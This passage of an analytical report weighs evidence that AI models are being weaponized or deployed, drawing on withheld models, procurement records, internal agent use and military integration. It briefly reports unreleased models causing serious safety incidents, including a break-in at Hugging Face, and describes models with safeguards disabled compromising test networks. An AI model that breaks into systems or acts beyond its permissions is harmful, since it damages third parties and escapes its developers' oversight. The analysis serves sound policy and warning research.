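The analyst therefore has to find out where the authors went. If they are credited on a commercial product, that explains why they stopped publishing. If they stop speaking at conferences and contributing to public code at the same time, and their employer does not say what they are doing, secret work becomes much more likely. This resembles the closed compound in Shenzhen, except that the analyst may notice the researchers' absence without knowing that a compound exists.

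A careful organisation could hide a programme by having the team keep publishing minor results, so that no gap appears in its publication record. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may already choose to publish material that no longer gives them an advantage. To an outsider, the two practices would look much the same.

### GPT-2 and the first famous refusal

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and declined to release the full version. It warned that people could use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. Over the next nine months it released four versions of increasing size, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

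OpenAI gave up almost no revenue by waiting, because it had no commercial language model to sell and did not open a paid service of this kind until 2020. Judged as a costly signal, the delay was therefore weak evidence that the model was dangerous. Some researchers made the same point. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear while making it harder for others to reproduce the work.

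In August 2019 two graduates of Brown University built their own version of the full GPT-2 model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published it, so outsiders could test it. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI could not have known this when it withheld the model in February, so its caution may have been reasonable, but the restriction did not show how much harm the model would do.

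### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 drew immediate comparisons with GPT-2, including in a Reddit discussion about whether the model was hype or marketing (InfoQ, 2026). Simon Willison, an independent software developer, defended the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), noting that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

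Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that Anthropic published a 244-page document on the model's abilities and risks, the first time it had issued one without making the model generally available to customers.

The restriction was more expensive than OpenAI's, but Anthropic still earned some revenue from the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it to approved customers from the day of the announcement, according to the company's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists 12 founding partners and roughly 40 operators of critical infrastructure, who paid $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. That was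 five times the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much more it would have earned from a general release. The company may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, and so have given up less than it appeared to. WaveSpeed quotes it as saying that it did not plan to make this model generally available but hoped eventually to let users deploy models of the same class at scale. By September, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.1 to the public. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes this as the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards. Anthropic therefore probably delayed much of the income instead of losing it.

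Outside evidence supported Anthropic's claim much better than it had supported OpenAI's in 2019. According to Build Fast with AI, Mozilla reported that it had used Mythos Preview to find 271 previously unknown flaws and had dealt with them in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. This showed that the model could carry out a whole attack rather than just find individual flaws, but it did not show that the model could defeat a well-defended company.

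By December a far more capable model was on sale to the public. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened network without help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

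A restriction is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. In April, Anthropic withheld a model that could beat a small network, while in December, OpenAI sold one that could beat a much harder network. The decision to restrict a model depends largely on whether the developer trusts its safeguards to stop the public from using the model's full ability.

The way Anthropic's partners handled the flaws is better evidence about weaponization than the restriction is. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws, which made them useless for attacking anyone with an updated browser. A state that planned to use such a model against foreign networks would have reason to keep its best discoveries secret, so inviting software companies to repair them is evidence against such a plan. This evidence is not conclusive, because an actor could disclose most of the flaws and keep a few secret, and outsiders can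 see only the repairs.

### When a government decides

Since June 2026, an observer can no longer safely assume that a US company withholding a model made that decision itself, as one could with OpenAI and GPT-2 in 2019. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order that called for voluntary government examination of leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

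Anthropic bore the cost of the withdrawal, so it was not expensive for the government in the way that mobilising an army would be. It is still evidence that officials considered the model important, because they would otherwise be unlikely to interrupt a leading company's business for 19 days. The use of export controls suggests they were worried about foreign access.

A foreign analyst who knew only that the models had disappeared could have suspected another cause, such as a military takeover of the technology. The models' return makes a temporary security concern more likely, but does not rule out military use, since armed forces can use a model that is also sold to the public. Outsiders would find it hard to reach a firmer conclusion. In November The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose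 details of the arrangement.

These interventions add another possible explanation for any future delay. An American model that is late may be unfinished, too expensive to run, unsafe in its developer's opinion, or held up by the government, and only some of these reasons relate to its abilities.

### Models at work inside the company

A developer can deploy a model internally without releasing it. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anyone waiting for a general release of that model would have missed the deployment altogether.

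The companies now do this internal work on a large scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures they have published. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by AI, with people mainly supervising and approving the results, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. By November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

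Developers may keep their strongest models internal for longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. If the companies did so, frontier models would normally go unreleased, and an observer could infer almost nothing from the lack of a release about whether the developer was using a model.

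Outsiders sometimes learn about withheld models from company publicity, accidents and employees who talk to reporters. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a major mathematical problem that had been unsolved for 150 years, and the company gained prestige by publicising the proof. Accidents may reveal more than publicity does. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for several serious safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These sources expose the work of large American companies better than that of a closed military laboratory.

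Independent testers help less than their name suggests because they depend on the developer for access. In October 2026, Stan (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications to protect trade secrets. Pistillo and colleagues note that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence from readers. Testers may therefore be silent about a model because a contract restricts what they can publish.

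### Which disclosure rules reach internal use

Several laws and codes now address what developers do with models before release. California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to give the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an American law firm, distinguishes this duty from the law's separate requirement to publish transparency reports. The summaries are confidential, and the law exempts them from public-records requests.

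New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also cover internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that all three frameworks call for developers to plan how they will manage the risks. Companies that signed the European code share their reports with the EU's AI Office, so most of this information also goes to officials. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 but will not require independent audits until 2028, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The public should then get at least redacted versions of the auditors' reports.

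Under these rules, a regulator could learn that a company has a powerful model in use and thinks it might cause a catastrophe. The rules are much less likely to expose weaponization, because they concern how the company assesses risk rather than who its users are. None of them requires a foreign army's laboratory to report anything to California or the EU.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report directly to the US government on how much authority they have given to AI agents, including how much compute the agents may use without permission and which decisions only people may make. Such reports would show how far internal deployment had gone, if someone independent checked them. Each company now chooses its own measures and publishes them when it likes, so even a sharp change in one company's figures is hard to compare with figures from other companies.

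### Verdict on the two kinds of silence

| Test | Research stops appearing | A developer withholds a model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a pretender | Low for a company that publishes little, higher for one that attracts staff through its papers | Almost nothing without a product to sell, possibly high with one |
| Reversibility | Easy, because authors can publish later | Easy, though customers may have gone elsewhere |
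| Innocent explanations | Competition, reorganisation, a move to blog posts | Safety, running costs, publicity, a government order |
| Visibility to outsiders | Fair, but a gap takes months to become clear | Good if the developer announces it, otherwise very poor |
| Faking and hiding | An employer can order a silence or cover one with minor papers | Easy to claim until outsiders test the model, and easy to hide by using it only internally |

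A general decline in publishing has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for weaponization, because competition causes it so often. If authors suddenly stop publishing on one topic and disappear from public view but stay with their employer, the ratio might be 3 to 5 for a serious secret project of some kind. The ratio for weaponization would be lower, perhaps 2, since the project could be commercial or defensive. These are rough guesses, and no one has counted how often AI teams go quiet for ordinary reasons.

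Withholding a model is modest evidence that its developer believes the model has crossed a capability threshold, but good outside tests are much stronger evidence that it has. For weaponization, the likelihood ratio is again about 1, meaning that a developer is about as likely to withhold a model whether or not it is being weaponized. The ratio is probably lower when the developer publicises the model and helps others repair the flaws the model finds. Withholding is almost no evidence about deployment, because the developer may already be using thousands of copies itself.

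## Military and government procurement

A developer can use a model inside its own company without telling anyone, but an army that wants to use one usually has to buy something first. Even if the model is free to download, the army needs servers, contractors to connect the model to its networks, and people to keep the system running. Governments advertise some of these contracts so that companies can compete for them, which gives outsiders a rare chance to read a military's own description of what it wants AI to do.

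An analyst assessing a military or government AI purchase has to work out how far the purchase has gone and what the system is for. How far it has gone is mainly evidence about deployment, because experiments tend to end before the expensive stages. The system's purpose is evidence about weaponization. An army could install an AI system for medical records in all its hospitals and maintain it for a decade without coming any closer to using AI as a weapon.

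### From a market inquiry to an upkeep budget

| Stage | What the buyer commits | Why a buyer might do it with no plan to use the system |
|---|---|---|
| Market inquiry | Staff time | To learn what companies can offer |
| Research grant | A modest sum, in return for findings | Curiosity, or fear of falling behind |
| Prototype | Enough money to build one working example | To find out whether the idea works |
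| Tender | A published request, and time to judge the bids | To test the market, since the buyer can still cancel |
| Award | A contract with a named supplier | The contract may cover only a trial |
| Production order | Money for many copies, and somewhere to put them | Waste, or support for a favoured company |
| Upkeep budget | Operators, spare capacity and repairs, year after year | Hardly any reason |

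A buyer can issue a tender at any stage of a purchase, whether for a study, a prototype or a thousand finished systems, so news that an army "has issued a tender" means little until the analyst knows what the tender is for.

The later stages are better evidence because most experiments never reach them. Suppose that at each of the six steps from inquiry to upkeep, 90 per cent of the projects that a military really means to use survive, but only half of the experiments do. Then:

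likelihood ratio after n steps = (0.9 ÷ 0.5)ⁿ

A project that has reached a tender, three steps on, has a ratio of about 6, which would raise a 5 per cent estimate that the military means to use the system to about 23 per cent. A project with an upkeep budget has a ratio of about 34, which would raise the same estimate to about 64 per cent. The survival rates behind these ratios are invented, and the ratios concern only whether the military means to use the system, not what the system does.

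A tender sometimes includes upkeep, which suggests that the buyer plans to use the system. In September 2025 China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university, asked for network security equipment, a system for maintaining it, five emergency-response drills and on-site staff for at least a year. A buyer who wanted only a demonstration would not need a year of on-site support. The request shows an intention to use the equipment, but it is not evidence of weaponization because the equipment was for ordinary network defence. For an AI system, the equivalent signs would be paid posts for operators, spare servers and a maintenance contract lasting several years.

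### The House committees' evidence

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The report cites purchasing records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of these records.

| Date | What the PLA sought | Bearing on weaponization |
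|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, for local adaptation | Very little |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system", to support development work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Some, though the servers were for development |
| May 2026 | Comments on running four families of Chinese models on an isolated network, to build software and AI agents | Little, and only at the inquiry stage |
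| 2 July | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records and assist clinical decisions | Almost none |
| 10 July | DeepSeek for a cyber range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | The most of the five |

The 10 July notice is for a cyber range, which is a place to practise, although it sounds like a request for a weapon. Defenders need realistic attacks to practise against, and a model could supply them. "Penetration" is also a common term in computer security. In July 2026 the National University of Defense Technology sought penetration testing of one of its own imaging systems, to find weaknesses and confirm that they were fixed. Civilian colleges buy similar training systems. In November 2024 许昌市政府采购服务中心 (2024), the procurement centre of the city of Xuchang, invited bids with a total budget of 6 million yuan for a vocational college's security laboratories,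 including one for practising attack and defence.

A unit that meant to attack foreign networks would also want a range to train on. The notice is therefore consistent with a real move, but also with defensive training or an experiment. IANS mentions no award, supplier or delivery.

The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Procurement records would rarely reveal such an operation, so its absence from them is weak evidence that none took place. The committees also received classified briefings and could have reported such a case in their classified annex.

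Some coverage confused seeking AI tools with using them. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, said the PLA was "actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for cyber training, but cited records of what the PLA had sought.

The committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The bureau's work is thought to include cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees judged with "moderate confidence" that the visits were a sign of a link between Zhipu and the bureau. In American intelligence reports, this phrase usually means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough for a higher rating.

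The public version of this evidence is very short. In the report's table of contents, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner list both the annex on the visits and the next one as starting on the same page. According to IANS, they did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have been negotiating a purchase, watching a sales demonstration or checking a supplier's security. Without more detail, an analyst should treat the visits as a possible market inquiry.

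Seyfferth (2026), relaying Bloomberg for the German site Dr. Web, reports that four of Zhipu's founders worked on a project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. Many scientists have research ties with their governments, and this one does not show that anyone bought a model.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, describes an inquiry into how Chinese models reach American companies' consumer platforms. The report makes a policy case, and the two Republican chairmen want to keep such models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They had reason to select the most alarming purchases, so their five examples cannot be used to judge what a typical PLA purchase looks like.

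### Independent studies of Chinese tenders

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET researchers Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined a much larger sample of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese. The PLA wanted AI for a very wide range of uses, including deepfakes, tracking ships, and controlling more than 80 airborne systems at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

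Most of the PLA requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were trial purchases or prototypes, and the documents did not show whether the PLA adopted any of the results. On this evidence, a typical PLA request for AI is closer to an experiment than to a real move to weaponize it.

Contract awards come at a later stage than requests. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The 2,090 with a stated value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. An award of that size is enough for a trial or a few servers, but far too little to equip a large force. The sample contains less than a third as many awards as requests, but the other requests did not necessarily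 fail, because some early award notices were missing and the PLA may publish a request without publishing the result.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a notice much like the one of 10 July, in which a military unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range in March 2025 that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models". Both notices use the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

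This confirms that the committees' example is not isolated, but it also means that one project may be counted twice. The Anhui unit may have issued a new tender because its first one failed, or because the range worked and it wanted another. A different unit may also have copied the wording. The July notice would be weaker evidence of progress if the first tender failed, and much stronger evidence if the unit was ordering a second range. Neither account shows which of these happened.

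McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, but also that public documents do not support comprehensive claims about its adoption of military AI. The more cautious statement fits their evidence better, since most of their examples are requests. They too have a policy aim: restricting China's access to American chips.

The best evidence that some purchases have gone beyond a request is in Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. They found dozens of documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools over six months on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of them, 100 Trust, appeared to earn much of its revenue from defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of renminbi.

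Hardware on that scale suggests more than curiosity, but it can run many programs, so it is weak evidence about any particular use. Cheung and Lau still call adoption "nascent" and cite Chinese military researchers who complained that one DeepSeek model sometimes produced unstable results, including overly aggressive choices of target. Reuters saw the study before publication and could not verify all the tenders, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

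### Papers and patents come earlier still

In the summer of 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, many from military institutions (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). Many of the researchers had used distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model can then run on local equipment without a connection to the stronger one.

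Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so it could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations at sea.

These papers are evidence of research, not of purchases. A simulated operation can show that an idea works, but not that any unit has received the system or the money to maintain it. An analyst can still use the papers to work out what to look for next. If the Academy's model were going into service, somebody would have to order hardware for real ships or drones and train crews to use it.

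Reuters' review and the Jamestown study of tenders are not fully independent, because Sunny Cheung, who co-wrote the study, also analysed more than 60 of the papers in Reuters' review. Reuters verified the papers and added about two dozen cases of its own.

### An American prototype that was already in use

Project Maven, a US military programme, went through most of the stages in public. In April 2017 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up a small team to use AI to find objects in drone footage. Google worked on the project, but after staff protests it decided in 2018 not to renew its contract.

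In May 2024 the US Army awarded the software company Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for a "Maven Smart System prototype". A year later the Defense Department raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million, to almost $1.3 billion, to pay for software licences. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had directed in a letter that the system become a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has an established place in the military's long-term plans and budget.

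Maven's official labels lagged behind its use. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for air strikes in February 2024, three months before the Army signed the "prototype" contract. An analyst who waited for programme status before treating the deployment as real would have been about two years late.

The extra money for licences was a better clue than the word "prototype", because licences are for people who will use the software. Even so, a contract ceiling is the most the government may order, and actual spending can be much lower. The analyst should look for actual orders and how many people or units each one covers.

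Maven began as an image-recognition tool, and its early contracts did not involve frontier language models, but it illustrates how an AI purchase develops. One case cannot show how often American prototypes reach this point, or whether Chinese ones do so at the same rate.

### Where the public trail ends

Publishing a tender takes little work, and the buyer can cancel it later. A government that wanted to appear more advanced than it was could publish a series of ambitious tenders. Keeping up the pretence would soon become expensive, because the government would have to pay suppliers, take delivery and assign staff.

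China's procurement notices do not appear to have been published for show to foreigners. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA described its needs so openly to attract commercial suppliers that do not usually work with the military. The documents they studied are no longer accessible online, and a government would have little reason to remove material it wanted foreigners to see. The removal also makes the research harder to check, because the study omits references to individual documents.

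Suppliers have their own reasons to exaggerate. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, cites a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have provided the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information. Such a claim helps a contractor find other customers, so it is weaker evidence than an award notice or a complaint from a unit that has used the product.

A military can also hide its purchases. The National University of Defense Technology published a June 2026 request for an AI teaching system in the name of "a certain unit", so even a notice for a harmless purchase may not name the buyer. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a study of more than 3,800 tenders from 2019 to 2025, in which the PLA sought advanced chips through a network of institutions and commercial firms. Classified purchases may never be made public.

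The most awkward gap in the public record is in the middle of the procurement sequence. McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to later ones that are non-public, open only to invited bidders or awarded without competition. If a prototype disappears from the public record, it may have failed or succeeded so well that the PLA moved it to a secret contract. Outsiders therefore lose sight of many projects just when evidence about them would be most useful.

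Procurement records are better for detecting large programmes than small teams, because some users need no contract. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with a free Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Anyone with a suitable computer can assemble such a tool, so a small military unit could do it with equipment it already owned and without issuing a tender.

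### Countries that publish more look busier

American procurement records can be very detailed. G2Xchange's *NVIDIA DGX H200 Systems* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Air Force published an award notice for just two Nvidia servers, along with a redacted explanation of why it had limited competition. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Active OTSB SB Contracts* lists suppliers, end dates and values. A foreign analyst who counted every such item could conclude that the United States was militarising AI faster than a country that published nothing.

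Contract values are also a poor guide to whether the United States or China spends more. The original ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract was $480 million, nearly as much as the total for all 2,090 Chinese awards with published values over two years. But the ceiling is a maximum for one programme, and the Chinese total leaves out everything the PLA buys in secret.

The United States also keeps much of its buying secret. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with companies including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX to put their AI systems on its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). Outsiders learned who the suppliers were, but such an announcement does not show what units do with the systems afterwards.

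Comparing a buyer with its own past is safer than comparing it with other buyers. If a military that usually publishes small, short contracts places a large order with several years of support, the change is significant even if its neighbours publish nothing. The analyst also has to check whether the publication rules have changed, because a new website or secrecy order can make a steady programme appear to surge or collapse.

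### Procurement on the five tests

| Test | Inquiry, research, prototype or tender | Production order, operators and upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a pretender | Low, and almost nothing for a tender it later cancels | High, and it rises every year |
| Reversibility | Easy | Harder, because people have trained on the system and units rely on it |
| Innocent explanations | Curiosity, training, defence, office work | Few for using the system, but many for its purpose |
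| Visibility to outsiders | Good where governments publish, otherwise poor | Fair in the United States, poor in China |
| Faking and hiding | Easy to fake, and easy to hide by inviting bidders privately | Hard to fake for long, but a state can hide it behind secret contracts |

As a rough guess, a single tender like the one of 10 July has a likelihood ratio of about 2 for weaponization. The offensive wording makes it stronger evidence than a data centre, but forces training defenders or experimenting would publish similar requests. The ratio for the January search for servers is probably nearer 1.5, and the ratios for the medical and office purchases are close to 1.

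A production order for an offensive system, with paid operators and several years of maintenance, might have a ratio of 10 or more. In a country that keeps such orders secret, failing to find one should barely lower the estimate. For the July cyber range, an order for several more ranges, with instructors and a long support contract, would be the most useful new evidence, while another one-off tender with the same wording would add very little.

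## Integration into military and critical systems

Integration means fitting a model into the systems and routines that a military force or public service relies on. A contract can give an army access to a model, but the model cannot harm an enemy until someone connects it to targets, weapons or foreign networks and decides who may use it. As evidence of a real move, integration is probably the closest AI equivalent to the field hospital an army sets up before an attack.

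### From a model to a military capability

According to Hickey, a force that converts a civilian model to military use has to research particular uses, combine the model with military hardware, test it in military conditions, make it work with existing defence systems and retrain staff. The longer this takes, the more likely outsiders are to notice.

| What the force needs | Earliest public trace | Likely timing |
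|---|---|---|
| Doctrine for using the model | Published strategies and manuals | Years before use |
| Trained operators | New courses, job categories and postings | Months or years before use |
| Connection to classified networks and live data | Announcements by the supplier or the ministry | Months before use, though the kind of data stays secret |
| Legal review | Usually none | Before use, in private |
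| Authority to act | Usually none | Perhaps days before use |
| Maintenance | Budgets and support contracts | Around the time the system enters service |
| Dependence | Lawsuits, complaints or disruption when the service stops | After use has begun |

These timings are estimates based on how armed forces adopt other equipment, and no one has tested them for frontier AI.

Doctrine is the easiest evidence to see early, but it may appear long before any capability exists. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2022 US strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all the armed forces. AI is supposed to organise the incoming information, and the plan extends to nuclear command and control. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to measure progress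 on the strategy.

Training is better evidence because it takes soldiers away from other work. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require it to train operating staff and test systems for their intended uses. An American force that follows these principles should therefore leave some evidence of training and testing. The report found that China had not formalised equivalent principles, so a lack of such evidence there would be less informative.

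Legal review and authority to act would be the most revealing steps if outsiders could see them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, states must assess whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, a review that a model for drafting office memos doesn't need. But governments rarely publish these reviews, and an order that lets a commander use a model against an enemy is likely to be even more secret.

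### Two ways to recognise a military model

*The GPT Dilemma*, which Hickey wrote while at OpenAI, examines four factors in a model's development and, for each, how easily another state could tell civilian from military use.

| Factor | How easily outsiders can tell |
|---|---|
| Model inputs | Very hard for algorithms, hard for data, slightly easier for compute |
| Model capabilities | Harder as models become more general and their abilities less certain |
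| System use cases | Easiest for hardware, moderate for software |
| System deployment | Easier if civilian and military versions specialise, harder if civilian advances carry over |

Hardware gives the best evidence of intent because a weapon's physical limits reveal something about its purpose. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile-defence system. Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed range that could reassure a rival.

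To describe how far civilian advances carry over, Hickey uses a ratio:

conversion rate = percentage gain in military capability ÷ percentage gain in civilian capability

If the rate were close to 1, nearly every civilian improvement would also be a military one, and the two would be very hard to tell apart. Hickey judged in 2024 that the rate was low because armed forces had barely integrated these models. It has probably risen since, though no one has measured it.

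*The LLM Mirage* defines AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to do physical, digital or psychological harm, or to give one side a decisive edge in a conflict. The definition also covers making either of these much easier, for instance by greatly reducing the skill or time an attacker needs. The harmful use must be possible immediately or after trivial modification, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not qualify.

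The definition applies to models of any size. The paper cites small models that Ukraine's armed forces run on modest hardware, with about a thousandth as many parameters as the smallest large language models. It also describes Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a system to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Hickey considers data a poor guide in general, but adds that the data used to adapt a model reveals more than the data used to train it initially. Zhousidun is a good example because few civilian customers would want it, though a researcher could build such a dataset without any navy adopting the result.

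Each approach has a serious weakness as a source of indicators. Hickey's best evidence is hardware, so the framework is least useful for cyber weapons, which may have none. The framework also separates military from civilian use, but many military systems are not weapons.

The definition in *The LLM Mirage* has the opposite problem. It treats "objective immediate capability" as enough to make a model weaponized, whatever the developer intends. A commercial model that can find and exploit serious software flaws could therefore count as weaponized even while its owner was using it to repair them. That may suit a regulator who wants to prevent harm, but a warning analyst needs to keep the capability threshold separate from the weaponization threshold. The definition also excludes models that need substantial retraining, an exclusion that will cover fewer systems as retraining gets cheaper.

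### A command that exists on paper

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the speech under a headline that implied the command already existed. Two months later, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, more accurately described it as Hegseth's proposal.

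The one-page memo, dated 30 November, sets deadlines of 4 December for directing the services on robotics career fields, 31 December for consulting Congress about new powers, and 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander. It is evidence that officials are working on the plan, and observers can check whether they meet the deadlines.

The command is due to reach initial operational capability (the ability to begin work with its first people and equipment) on 1 October 2027. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, had already reported a start late in 2027, so the schedule had not slipped in its first two months. That is mildly encouraging, but Hegseth could still miss the date with few consequences.

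No operating unit existed yet at the start of December 2026. The command had no permanent commander, and creating a command of this kind requires a law. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so an analyst who waited for the law might miss real work starting under existing powers.

*US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that an Army memo of 1 October orders the service's vice chief of staff to establish a similar command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will create a component of the new joint command. These orders make it less likely that the effort is just for show, but they all follow from one political decision and should not count as independent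 evidence.

The career fields are probably the best sign to watch, because a service that creates a new speciality has to recruit, train and promote people in it for years, which is a lot of effort for a display. But the command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, and many drones use small specialised models. Even a fully staffed command would therefore be much stronger evidence about drones than about frontier AI.

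### Grok and the strikes on Iran

A lawsuit made public one military use of a frontier model. In June 2026 the Trump administration sought to intervene in a case that could restrict xAI's Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. The Pentagon's AI chief submitted a sworn declaration about Grok, xAI's model. According to Dunya News' *Pentagon used Elon Musk's Grok AI to fire missiles at Iran* (2026), the official said the US military had used Grok in strikes on Iran and named it as one of three products ready to support critical missions at the top secret level.

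News outlets described Grok's role differently. The headline of the Iran Herald's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, which reproduces an article from the Russian state outlet RT, suggests that Grok took a direct part in the attack. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) more cautiously reports an official's claim that the attacks involved Grok. A model could be "used" in strikes to summarise reports for planners or to choose targets, and only the second use would make it part of the weapon in a strong sense.

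The declaration is still good evidence of deployment, because a false sworn statement, unlike most false press releases, can bring a criminal penalty. The official was also addressing an American judge, so impressing a foreign government was probably not the main purpose. However, the administration wanted the data centres to keep running, so it had a strong reason to stress how much the military needed them.

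In the same filing, the official argued that xAI's data centres must be treated like munitions plants in future conflicts. The filing presents the buildings themselves as something the armed forces cannot easily do without. The roughly 40 infrastructure operators that received Claude Mythos Preview are less dependent on it, since an operator who uses a model to look for software flaws can go back to older tools if it disappears.

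Dependence of this kind is hard to fake for long, because an outage would show whether the unit can carry on normally without the model. Claiming it is also risky for a government, since publicly saying that a commercial site supports combat could make the site a target.

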